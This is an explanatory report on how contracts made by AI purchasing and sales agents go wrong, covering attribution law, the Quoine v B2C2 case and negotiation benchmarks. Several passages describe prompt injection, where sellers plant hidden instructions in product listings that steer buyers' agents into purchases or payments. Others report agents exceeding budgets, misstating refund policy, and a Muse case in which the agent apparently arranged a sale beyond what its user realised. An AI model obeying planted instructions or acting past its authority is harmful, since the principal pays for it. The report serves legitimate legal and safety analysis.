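# Safeguards for AI agents that make contracts on someone's behalf

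## AI agents that make contracts, and how such contracts go wrong

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps and takes actions, such as placing an order, with little human involvement. Companies use AI agents to buy supplies, deal with customers and negotiate prices, and consumers use them to shop. The resulting contracts usually bind the person or firm using the agent, even if that person or anyone at that firm did not want them. Safeguards are technical and legal measures that make unwanted contracts rarer, detect them early, or settle who pays for them.

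The practice is growing quickly from a very small base. AI agents placed 197 times as many orders in the days around Black Friday 2026 as in the 2025 peak season, according to Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the fraud-prevention company's own network of merchants. The average agent order in the 2026 season was $218, compared with $98 for a direct purchase. Forter counted only orders that the agent itself completed, not purchases shoppers made themselves after asking a chatbot for advice. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that more than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150. Figures for trade between firms are harder to find. Accio, Alibaba's AI workbench for business-to-business commerce, had 100,000 paying firms in the quarter to September 2026, double the previous quarter,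 according to company results reported in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026). However, this figure counts users, and a firm can pay for such a tool without letting it sign anything.

### From an instruction to a binding order

Suppose an office manager types, "Reorder toner for the third-floor printers, we need it by Friday." The agent's software passes this sentence to a large language model, along with the firm's standing instructions and a list of tools, which are functions the model can call. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a basic division in which the model plans and the tools, usually ordinary deterministic code, carry out the actions.

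The model produces only text, so it cannot buy anything by itself. Instead, it writes requests for software to run, such as a request to look up which printers are on the third floor. The software returns the answer to the model, which then writes requests to find out which cartridge fits, which supplier has it, what it costs and whether it will arrive by Friday. The model then writes a request to place an order, with a product number, quantity, price and address, and a tool sends it to the supplier. The supplier's system checks stock and payment and returns an acceptance. This normally forms a contract, though perhaps no person on either side has read it. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that the order can probably still bind the user under American law. The legal step that binds the user is called attribution, which means treating an AI agent's action as the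 action of a particular person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a 2024 model law from the United Nations' trade-law commission also addresses attribution.

Planning and acting fail in different ways. A deterministic tool that carries out an action handles identical requests identically, so a bug in it recurs until someone fixes it. A language model doing the planning can turn the same instruction into different plans, so an agent that places an order correctly one day may get the same order wrong the next.

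An agent can reach the supplier's checkout through the store's ordinary web pages or through a commerce protocol, an agreed format in which the store's system sends the agent a checkout directly. On web pages, according to IMDA, the model interprets a screenshot of the browser and selects an action, such as a click at certain coordinates, which a separate layer of software performs. The share of agent orders on Forter's network placed through store pages rose from 15% in the week of September 7, 2026, to 80% in the week of November 23. Much of the rise probably comes from Muse, the agent that Meta introduced in September, which buys through store pages and placed more than half of the agent orders in that later week. The shift matters for errors because a model plausibly has more to misread on a page designed for people, with its banners and pre-ticked boxes, than in a list of labelled fields.

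Stores also help determine what an agent can do. The e-commerce company Shopify has extended WebMCP, a way for a web page to offer functions to an agent in the browser, into its checkout. *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* (Southern, 2026) reports that an agent can now update a shopper's checkout and place the order once the shopper confirms it. The change covers all of Shopify's eligible merchants, according to *Shopify Opens Store Checkouts to AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026). Amazon, by contrast, blocks outside agents, according to *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (PYMNTS, 2026).

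### The people and firms involved

The word "agent" had a legal meaning long before it was applied to software, and this causes some confusion. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes the American legal definition, in which one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents to do so. The agent must also act only for the principal's benefit. Because software does not consent to anything, it is safer to call a person who acts for another a "human agent" and to keep "AI agent" for the program.

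The principal is the person or firm on whose behalf the AI agent acts. The provider is the company that builds the AI agent and supplies it to others. The deployer is a firm that uses an AI agent in its own business, so it is often the principal as well. The counterparty is the other party to the contract, and it may use an AI agent of its own.

When Muse buys shoes for a shopper, Meta is the provider, the shopper is the principal and the shoe shop is the counterparty. When a furniture chain licenses a sales agent for its website, the software company is the provider, the chain is both deployer and principal, and the customer is the counterparty. IMDA splits the provider's side into the model developer, the makers of the tools, the platform used to assemble the agent, and the company that assembles it. The split matters when something goes wrong, because a model developer can shape the agent's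 basic behaviour but knows little about how people will use it, while a deployer knows the use well but can hardly change the model.

### What causes an erroneous contract

A contract made through an AI agent is erroneous if the principal did not want it, or did not want it on those terms. The error can begin with the principal's instructions. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare instructions to contracts because people cannot spell out every preference over a large set of choices, just as they cannot write a contract that covers every contingency. More careful wording helps, but by their argument it cannot close every gap. The model fills whatever gaps remain. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, imagine a shopping agent that fills one by buying 100 self-heating mugs for a customer who wanted one.

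Sometimes a model misreads an instruction that would have been clear to any person who knew the situation. In Stern and Greenwood's example, a customer needs to attend a conference in Paris, Texas, and the agent books a trip to Paris, France. The customer may lose more than the fare, since even a full refund does not make up for missing the conference.

A sound plan can also go wrong because of bad data. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case that IMDA discusses, the operator of a cryptocurrency exchange had failed to update some security credentials, and its system lost access to outside market prices. A trading firm's algorithm then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin on the exchange at about 250 times the market rate. The programs were deterministic and used no language model, so the case is a warning that a better model does not fix a broken price feed.

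Ordinary software faults can also make contracts go wrong. Suppose a tool sends an order and the supplier accepts it, but the acceptance gets lost on the way back. A badly written tool will treat the silence as a failure and send the order again. Duplicate orders, another of Stern and Greenwood's examples, can arise this way even when the model's plan is correct.

The other side can also manipulate the agent. A language model receives both its principal's instructions and the contents of a web page as text, and it does not reliably keep the two apart. A dishonest seller can exploit this by adding a line to a product description, invisible to human visitors, that tells purchasing agents to choose the three-year service plan. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection. Unlike the other causes, prompt injection lets someone profit from the error, which gives them a reason to repeat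 it.

A seller's agent can give a customer the wrong terms. If the furniture chain's sales agent promises a 90-day right of return when the chain's policy allows 30 days, the customer may buy because of that promise. The chain wanted the sale, but with a 30-day right of return.

It can be hard to tell these causes apart afterwards. In *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Sood (2026) recounts a case from screenshots posted by Matt Robb, a Facebook Marketplace seller who used Muse to handle a listing in September 2026. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, shared Robb's address and arranged a pickup before Robb realised that anyone was coming. Meta was still investigating when Sood wrote. It was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions, which would be a failure of the agent, or had acted on authorisation it already had, which would be closer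 to a principal agreeing to more than he realised.

### Isolated and correlated errors

The size of the problem depends on how often errors occur and whether they occur together. Suppose a firm's purchasing agent places 10,000 orders a month, spread evenly over 30 days, at an average of $400 each, for a total of $4 million. The firm is both deployer and principal, and its suppliers are the counterparties. If 0.5% of the orders are wrong (an assumed rate, not a measured one), the agent makes 50 erroneous contracts a month, worth $20,000. The loss may be much smaller or larger than that. A box of unopened toner can be returned for little more than the postage, while a wrong part that stops a production line can cost many times its price.

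If errors are isolated, so that one wrong order doesn't make the next more likely to be wrong, the monthly count stays close to 50. Its standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.005 × 0.995), or about 7, so in roughly 19 months out of 20 the firm will find between 36 and 64 bad orders. It can budget for that.

Correlated errors share a cause, so a single fault spoils every order until someone stops it. Suppose the agent never makes an isolated error, but once a month its price feed fails for 3.6 hours and every order in that time is wrong. Since 3.6 hours is 0.5% of a 30-day month, the firm again has 50 bad orders and an error rate of 0.5%. If the feed instead fails once a year, for about 43 hours, the rate over the year is still 0.5%, but the firm takes on 600 bad orders, worth $240,000, in under two days. These firms all have the same average error rate, but the last one needs much more cash in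 reserve and a much faster way to notice trouble.

How long a fault lasts depends largely on how often someone checks the agent's work. IMDA mentions a company whose staff review their agent's purchases only once a week, after they are made. At about 333 orders a day, a fault that began just after one review would spoil about 2,333 orders, worth about $933,000, before the next review.

Errors from misreading unusual requests will mostly be isolated, but those from broken feeds, software faults and vague standing instructions tend to be correlated. A vague standing instruction, for example, affects every order it governs. Hadfield and Koh argue that AI agents' errors might be more correlated than people's because the same agent is "copied" within and between firms, and that the resulting mistakes do not cancel out in the aggregate. They cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading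 probably worsened a fall that wiped about $1 trillion off the markets in 15 minutes. Their argument concerns what could happen, and the crash involved trading algorithms, not language models. But it depends on many principals relying on few agents, which is already the case in online shopping. In the last full week of November 2026, three agents (Muse, Grok and ChatGPT) placed 90% of the agent orders on Forter's network.

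### What the safeguards are for

Different safeguards act at different stages of a bad order. Performance requirements set a measured level of reliability that an agent must reach before it may act and maintain while it acts, so that fewer errors occur. Authority limits restrict what the agent may agree to by price, quantity or supplier, so that the ordering tool rejects an order for 100 mugs regardless of the model's plan. Human oversight gives a person a chance to catch a bad order before it takes effect, or a run of bad orders soon after it starts. Logging keeps a time-ordered record of the agent's instructions, inputs and actions, which someone would need as evidence of what Robb had and had not allowed Muse to do.

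Registration links each deployed agent to a responsible person, so that a counterparty left with a bad contract can find someone to hold accountable. Hadfield and Koh found in 2025 that AI agents had no such system, although people and companies have long needed a registered identity to use the courts. *Law at the Speed of AI* would require AI agents to be registered before they engage in any material economic conduct.

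## Who is bound by a contract the principal did not want

If a firm's AI purchasing agent orders the wrong toner, the firm normally has to pay for it. Legislators and courts usually treat the agent as a tool and the order as the act of whoever used it. A principal can sometimes get out of the contract, mostly when the counterparty knew or should have known that something was wrong. Few ordinary mistakes are that obvious to the counterparty, so the principal has a financial reason to prevent them.

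### The default rule

The Model Law on Automated Contracting gives the fullest statement of this default. It is a template statute that the United Nations General Assembly recommended to all states in December 2024, and the UN's trade-law commission published it with a guide to each article (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law covers any computer system that can act without needing a person to review or intervene. It expressly includes systems that can give different outputs for the same input, so it applies to agents built on language models as well as to older trading programs.

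Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed what the system did in forming it. The contract may still be invalid for other reasons. For example, if a firm and its supplier have agreed that a person must sign every order above $10,000, a $12,000 order that nobody signed may be invalid.

The Model Law doesn't require human oversight, but it leaves in force other laws that may, such as rules on the ethical use of AI. A system that a person supervises still counts as automated under the Model Law, and UNCITRAL says the definition includes the word "necessary" for this reason. A firm therefore can't make its agent's orders less binding under article 5 by leaving them unread.

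Article 7 sets out who a system's action is attributed to. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, perhaps in the rules of a trading platform they both joined, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide lists relevant factors, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The user need not have known what the system was doing, and an unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent attribution.

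The firm whose agent places 10,000 orders a month deployed the agent, wrote its instructions and receives the goods, so all the orders are the firm's own, including the 50 wrong ones. A shopper who uses Meta's Muse has much less control over the software. But article 7 does not depend on who operates the system, and the shopper is using it to buy shoes, so a court would probably still attribute the order to the shopper. The shopper may have a separate claim against Meta, which the Model Law leaves to other law.

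Attribution does not depend on fault either. An agent's orders are attributed to the firm using it, whether the firm tested the agent for months or never tested it. Testing may help the firm defend against a negligence claim, where a court would consider the standard of care, meaning the caution it expects of a reasonable firm in the same position.

A model law has no legal force until a state enacts it, so a firm needs to check whether the state whose law governs its contracts has done so. Enactment can be slow, but more than 90 states had enacted the commission's 1996 model law on electronic commerce by 2024, when the commission adopted the new one. The Commonwealth has drafted a model law on digital trade to help its members adopt the commission's newer texts, including the 2024 model law, according to *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw.

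Courts can reach a similar result without any special statute. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt that travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, so it did not have to decide whether the chatbot had changed the contract. A furniture chain could face the same kind of claim if its sales agent promises a longer return period than the chain allows.

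### The American rules

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every American state except New York has adopted in some form, has much the same default. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program used to start an action or respond to one without a person's review. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or read the resulting terms. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which the other side can prove in any manner. The drafters' comments treat an electronic agent as its user's tool, so what it does counts as the user's act.

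Section 10 lets an individual undo some errors. Suppose a shopper types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's website, and the site takes the order without offering a chance to check it. The shopper can cancel the effect of the mistake by telling the shop promptly after discovering it, following the shop's reasonable instructions for returning or destroying the goods, and not using or benefiting from them. The shop cannot remove this right in its terms.

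Section 10 is little help to someone whose own AI agent makes the mistake, because it covers an error that an individual makes in dealing with another person's electronic agent. When a shopping agent misreads a clear instruction, the individual has arguably made no error. A shop can also defeat the right by showing a confirmation page, and it could argue that the page gave enough opportunity to correct the error even if the shopper's agent clicked through it without the shopper seeing it. In the running example, no individual deals with the supplier.

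Where these rights don't apply, section 10 refers the parties to their contract and to other law, including the ordinary law of mistake. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of American case law, lets a party escape a contract over its own serious mistake about a basic assumption only if the other party caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcement would be unconscionable. The mistaken party must also not have borne the risk of the mistake. A supplier could argue that a firm took that risk when it let software buy $4 million of goods a month without review.

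### Escaping an unexpected action

Article 8 of the Model Law offers a more specific way out of an unwanted contract. UNCITRAL's official text puts the whole article in square brackets to show that a state can enact the rest of the law without it. Some participants in the drafting thought existing contract law could handle the problem and worried that a special rule would interfere with that law. Others thought the rule would be useful in some countries.

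The article concerns unexpected actions. A counterparty may not rely on an automated system's action if, in light of all the circumstances:

- the party to which the action is attributed could not reasonably have expected it; and
- the counterparty knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this party did not expect it.

A court would consider what the party could reasonably have expected when the action took place, given the type of transaction, the purpose of the contract, trade custom and the parties' past dealings. The party's actual surprise is not enough. For the counterparty, it is enough that it knew or that a reasonable person in its situation would have known. Parties can agree to different rules, so a supplier's standard terms may remove the protection.

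Article 8 covers programming errors and outside interference, as well as systems that work as designed but still produce something unexpected. It therefore suits language models better than a rule limited to malfunctions, since a model can misinterpret an instruction without malfunctioning. It should also help against prompt injection, since a seller who plants hidden instructions can hardly deny knowing that the buyer did not expect the result.

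In the running example, the firm has bought the same $400 box of toner from one supplier for a year. A fault in the supplier's price list changes the price to $100,000, and the firm's agent accepts. A salesperson sees the order and ships the box. The firm could not reasonably have expected its agent to pay 250 times the usual price, and the salesperson should have realised this. If the state has enacted article 8 and the parties have not agreed otherwise, the supplier cannot hold the firm to the order.

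The firm's position would be weaker if it had left its agent running after the agent accepted absurd prices, because it would then be hard to argue that another such purchase could not reasonably have been expected. Knowing only that about 0.5% of orders go wrong should hurt the firm's case less, because article 8 concerns the particular action. Still, UNCITRAL lists information about a system's design and operation as potentially relevant, so the supplier could use the firm's own error reports as evidence.

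Now suppose the agent orders a $400 box of cartridges that do not fit any printer the firm owns. The price and quantity are normal, and other offices buy the same cartridges every day. Even if the firm could not have expected this order, the supplier had no reason to know that, so Article 8 does not protect the firm. It owes $400 unless the supplier accepts returns or some other rule applies.

Many erroneous contracts probably look more like the cartridges than the $100,000 toner. If 49 of the firm's 50 wrong orders in a month are plausible and of average value, the firm is still bound by contracts worth $19,600. Some cases fall in between. A firm that normally buys one box might order 100 because its agent has gone wrong, or because it is stocking a new office. An identical order arriving two seconds after the last one is a stronger sign of an error, particularly if the supplier has seen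 duplicates from that customer before.

### *Quoine v B2C2*

In the toner example, a salesperson saw the price, but often the supplier's side is automated too, and nobody there knows about the contract until later. The main judicial discussion of this problem is in the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98% of the market-making on it, posting offers to buy and sell so that other users always had someone to trade with. A program set Quoine's offers using prices from other exchanges. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some login passwords but forgot to update this program to match. The program stopped posting new offers for trades between Ethereum and Bitcoin, and no warning appeared because someone had disabled the relevant alert. Over the next six days, the remaining offers dwindled.

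On April 19 the exchange's software calculated from the few offers left that two traders no longer had enough collateral for the Ethereum they had borrowed. To repay the loans, it automatically bought Ethereum on their behalf at the best price available. It did not check whether they could afford the purchases, and it committed one trader, who had about 13.5 Bitcoin, to pay around 3,000.

The sellers' side was automated as well. B2C2, a trading firm, normally calculated its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. Its director Maxime Boonen, who wrote almost all of the software, had programmed it to sell at 10 Bitcoin per Ethereum when there were too few offers to use. In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 Ethereum for about 3,092 Bitcoin. At the market rate of about 0.04 Bitcoin per Ethereum, it would have received about 12.

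Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract. Under the exchange's terms, a filled order was irreversible. Quoine mainly argued that the two traders had been mistaken about the price, so there were no valid contracts. Under Singapore law, one party's mistake about a fundamental term makes a contract void if the other party actually knew of the mistake. If the other party merely ought to have known, a court can set the contract aside only if that party also acted unconscionably.

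Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. Four of the five chose that of the programmer, Boonen. Because B2C2's software was deterministic, they reasoned that one could infer his state of mind from what it did. They asked whether he wrote the fallback price with actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken party would ever accept it, and whether he was acting to take advantage of such a mistake. They also counted anything that Boonen, or whoever was running the program, learned before the contracts were formed.

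Boonen passed this test easily. He had included the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and he did not learn of Quoine's fault until after the trades. He could have known of the traders' mistake only by foreseeing "a perfect storm of events". The majority also held that the traders' mistake concerned how the exchange would operate, not a term of the contracts. B2C2 therefore won its contract claim. The trial judge had already declined to make Quoine hand over the Bitcoin, because its price had risen so much, and had left damages for later.

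The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He thought any reasonable trader who learned what had happened could only have concluded that there had been a major system error. B2C2 had thought so too, and the next morning it sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not accept every result of an obvious breakdown. His remedy would have protected innocent third parties who had bought the Bitcoin in the meantime.

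The majority answered that the traders had chosen to let algorithms make their contracts and had not bargained for a right to review them, so a court should not give them one afterwards. This has some force on an exchange, where people need to know which trades will stand. But Mance also made a good point about the programmer test, which requires the programmer to have thought, perhaps a year earlier, that every possible acceptance of a price would be a mistake. A court that applies the test ignores how strange the market looked on the night of the trades, which is usually the best evidence of a mistake.

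Neither test works easily for an AI agent built on a language model. The majority's test depends on tracing an output back to a human choice, such as the figure of 10 Bitcoin that Boonen typed into his program. If a supplier's sales agent quotes $100,000 for a box of toner, there may be no such choice. The model's developer knew nothing about toner, the company that assembled the agent set no prices, and the supplier told the agent only to negotiate a good deal. If none of them had the required knowledge, the supplier keeps the windfall. Part of the test still works if a sales manager notices the absurd price before a customer accepts it and leaves the agent running to profit from it, because the manager then has the required knowledge. The trial judge foresaw the difficulty and expected the law to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that might be said to have "a mind of its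 own".

Mance's test can be applied without a programmer and would give a sensible result for the $100,000 toner, but it would help much less with the wrong cartridges. A reasonable supplier would see nothing odd in that order, because only someone who knows which printers the firm owns could spot the error. If a court assumed that the reasonable supplier knew this too, almost any mistake would become obvious and suppliers could rely on very few contracts. Mance also had in mind a fundamental error in the normal operation of the computers, whereas a model that picks the wrong cartridge may be operating normally.

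Article 8 would not clearly have settled the case either. The two traders could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market rate, but B2C2 would have disputed whether it could "reasonably be expected to have known" that they didn't expect it. UNCITRAL's guide ties the first party's expectations to the time of the action but sets no time for judging the counterparty's knowledge. B2C2 may be able to rely on the trades if a court considers what it could have known around midnight, when nobody was watching, but it loses if the court considers what a person looking at the trades would have realised. The same doubt arises over the $100,000 toner order if the supplier's system accepts it overnight without a salesperson.

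### Consumers' digital assistants

A consumer is usually less able than a firm to test an AI agent or to absorb a bad purchase. In May 2025 the European Law Institute, which drafts proposals for improving European law, published model rules for this situation. The rules have 25 articles, according to the institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, and like UNCITRAL's text they have no force unless legislators adopt them.

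Article 22 of the ELI DACC Model Rules limits the attribution of a digital assistant's actions to the consumer when they depart from reasonable expectations. The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) presents it as a safeguard for cases of malfunction or overreach. It would probably apply to an assistant that buys 100 mugs for someone who wanted one. Under article 8 of the Model Law, that customer would also have to show that the shop knew or should have known that the customer did not expect the order. The Institute's summary of article 22 includes no such condition. If the article works as summarised, a shop could lose the sale even though the order looked normal.

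At the webinar, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned whether the rules are fair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission thought some of the rules might be rigid enough to hold back innovation. There is still a reasonable case for them, because a shop can spread the cost of occasional cancelled orders over all its sales, while one bad order may be a large loss for a household. The rules also reduce surprises by requiring the assistant's supplier to let consumers confirm purchases, object to them or opt out entirely.

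The argument is weaker for the firm in the running example, because it places thousands of orders, can measure its agent's errors and can spread their cost as a shop can. The European Law Institute has since begun work on model contract terms for consumers and businesses, which is due to finish in March 2027 (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*). Such terms could change the default between parties that adopt them.

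### Agency law and the limits of authority

Suppose a firm tells a human purchasing officer never to spend more than $1,000, and the officer orders $5,000 of paper. The officer had no actual authority to place that order, but it still binds the firm if the firm's own conduct gave the supplier reason to believe the officer had authority. Lawyers call this apparent authority. Without either kind of authority, the firm is bound only if it later approves the order.

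Some scholars would extend these rules to software. In *Artificial Agents and the Contracting Problem* (2009), Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued that treating software as an agent would divide the risk of errors more sensibly than treating it as a mere tool. The principal could then argue that the program had exceeded its authority, a defence that the tool view doesn't allow.

American agency law does not currently treat computer programs as agents. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) describes programs as instruments of their users, because only a person can legally be an agent. In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), Deven Desai and Mark Riedl likewise argue that humans are responsible for what AI agents do and that software should not become a legal person. They put more trust in technical controls on what one program can do to another.

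In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt uses agency law as a guide to what can go wrong when someone delegates. An AI agent may have information its principal lacks, have wide discretion, and not serve the principal loyally. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work well on software that acts very quickly and makes decisions people can't interpret. A purchasing officer who knows about a $1,000 limit on their authority may obey it for fear of losing the job. An AI agent has no job to lose, so a limit that exists only in its written instructions depends on the model following them.

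The Model Law does not fully settle the dispute. UNCITRAL treats automated systems as tools with no will of their own, yet states that article 7 is not intended to displace the law of agency. The two are easy to reconcile when a human agent uses the software. If an office manager runs a purchasing agent for the firm, article 7 may attribute the order to the manager, and agency law then determines whether it binds the firm. Whether the software itself could exceed its authority is a separate question. Tang doubted that the line between tools and agents is as clear as it sounds, because the European Law Institute's rules classify digital assistants as tools but give them agent-like features.

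Agency law would probably protect principals less than it first appears. Suppose a firm instructs its AI agent not to buy from a certain product range but never tells the supplier. The supplier has filled the agent's orders for a year, and the firm has paid every invoice. With a human agent, that history would normally be good evidence of apparent authority, and the undisclosed limit would not matter. The firm would not be bound only if the supplier knew of the limit or had reason to suspect it, which is close to the rule in article 8.

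Courts could go further and let a secret limit on the agent's authority release the principal from the contract. The supplier would then bear the loss, though it could not have detected the error. A supplier misled by a human agent can at least sue that person for wrongly claiming to have authority, but software has no money to pay such a claim. If 0.5% of $400 orders go wrong, the supplier would lose an average of up to $2 per order, or $20,000 a month if it filled all 10,000. Checking each order is worthwhile only if the check costs less than that, and a phone call would cost more. The supplier would more likely raise its prices or refuse orders from AI agents.

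If the supplier bore the loss from unwanted contracts and raised prices for everyone to cover it, customers with reliable agents would pay for the errors of those with bad ones. The firm that chose the agent would also have less reason to test and restrict it. Holding the supplier to a limit is much easier to justify when its system can read that limit before accepting an order, because rejecting a prohibited order then costs the supplier little more than the sale.

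## Testing an agent and setting the performance it must reach

A firm that has to pay for its AI agent's mistakes needs to know how often the agent will make them. Since 2025, researchers have run tens of thousands of simulated negotiations between AI agents, along with a few trials using real goods. Newer models do much better on some of these tests, but a model can make almost no mistakes in one kind of deal and do very badly in another. A firm therefore has to test its agent on the firm's own orders and decide beforehand what result is good enough.

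### Keeping to a price limit

The clearest mistake an agent can make is to accept a price its principal has ruled out. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate the prices of electronics, vehicles and houses. The buyer's agent had a budget, the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and they had instructions to refuse any deal above the budget or below the wholesale cost, respectively. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, over 50 products and five budgets, for a total of 20,250 negotiations.

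As a buyer, GPT-3.5 went over budget in 6.25% of cases, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, did so in 11.76%. Six of the other seven models had rates between 0.36% and 2.98%. These rates depend heavily on the budgets the researchers set. Some were below the seller's cost, so the buyer's only right answer was to walk away, and no buyer overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest negotiator of the nine, but it still went over budget in 2.73% of cases, compared with 0.36% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

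Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, set a harder problem, in which a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. The buyer knew only roughly how many it could resell, so its agent had to work out expected sales to tell whether a contract would lose money. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the 2,160 negotiations where each model faced a copy of itself, the cheapest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time. The middle tier did so 0.6% of the time, and the three flagships (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max) never did in 720 negotiations. Two older models that don't reason through a problem before answering made nearly all the loss-making contracts.

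One of those two was GPT-4o-mini. It had the best record of any buyer in the budget experiment, but here it accepted loss-making contracts as a buyer 33.9% of the time. Checking a price against a budget takes one comparison, whereas judging a contract against uncertain demand takes several steps of arithmetic. A model's error rate on one task can therefore be almost useless for predicting its error rate on another.

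Liang and Xu's conclusion that written instructions are enough of a safeguard for the upper tiers seems too strong. When flagships from different vendors negotiated with each other, 3 of 1,440 contracts lost money for one side. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) covers 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models and reports that such models still accept deals at a loss and fail to walk away when no price suits both sides. A profitable deal always existed in Liang and Xu's game, which may explain part of the difference.

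### Comparing offers and getting a good price

An order can stay within every limit and still be a poor one. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent had to find the business that met all the customer's requirements at the lowest price, and the researchers ran every experiment five times. The agents chose whichever offer arrived first 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. If purchasing agents behave like this, suppliers will gain more from answering quickly than from charging less.

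The agents also made worse decisions when they had more options. When the search tool returned 100 results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. It fell by 44% with GPT-5, though the researchers ran that model with minimal reasoning.

Work from 2026 suggests that these habits have lasted. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes frontier models that fixate on current bids and don't investigate other buyers. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can accurately work out what the other side wants but don't reliably get better deals as a result. The opening offers largely determined the terms their agents ended up with.

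In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, weak models paid 1% to 2% more than a strong model did when buying from the same strong seller. Houses dominate that average, so it may not apply to office supplies. But if the firm that spends $4 million a month through its agent overpaid by 2%, it would lose $80,000 a month, four times the face value of its 50 wrong orders.

People may not notice such losses, so a firm that relies on complaints from its staff may never learn that its agent buys badly. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had 69 employees tell its model, Claude, what they wanted to sell and what they might buy. Their agents, each with $100 to spend, then made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without human intervention. In parallel markets run only for the study, Anthropic gave some employees the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item,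 Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and of 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them.

Some mistakes were easier to see. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

### Dealing with people who want to cheat

Some sellers in Microsoft's market used fake awards, invented reviews, scares about rivals' hygiene, or prompt injection (instructions to the agent planted in the seller's description). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the dishonest business when they met prompt injection. But Sonnet 4.5 was also one of two models that took the first offer every time in some conditions, so an agent that resists fraud may still fail to compare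 prices.

Human customers have been more inventive. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, showed the agent what it had paid for each item, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. After these changes, the shop rarely had a loss-making week. Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the same system. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the agent lost more than $1,000 in that trial, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

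Newer models are better at arithmetic, at obeying limits and at ignoring crude tricks. There is less evidence that they shop around or can cope with people determined to exploit them. Even newer models have come out since these experiments, so the published rates may well overstate how often a current agent makes mistakes on simple orders, though a firm can't tell by how much without testing.

### Defining the error

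The firm first has to define an error precisely enough that two people checking the same order would agree on whether it is one. For a purchasing agent, one workable definition is any order that differs from the correct one in product, quantity, delivery date or contract terms, or that exceeds the price limit. Bergemann and colleagues let their agents chat freely but make binding offers only through a separate tool, so a program could compare every accepted price with the agent's limit. A firm's ordering tool can provide the prices for the same check.

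An agent that never orders anything makes no erroneous contracts, so the firm needs to set a minimum completion rate, such as 95% of valid instructions, as well as a maximum error rate. The two goals can conflict. When Bergemann and colleagues trained a model by rewarding it for its results, it closed more deals but on worse terms, which they attribute to a reward that didn't distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance. A third measure, the average price paid compared with what a competent buyer would pay, would reveal gradual losses from poor bargaining.

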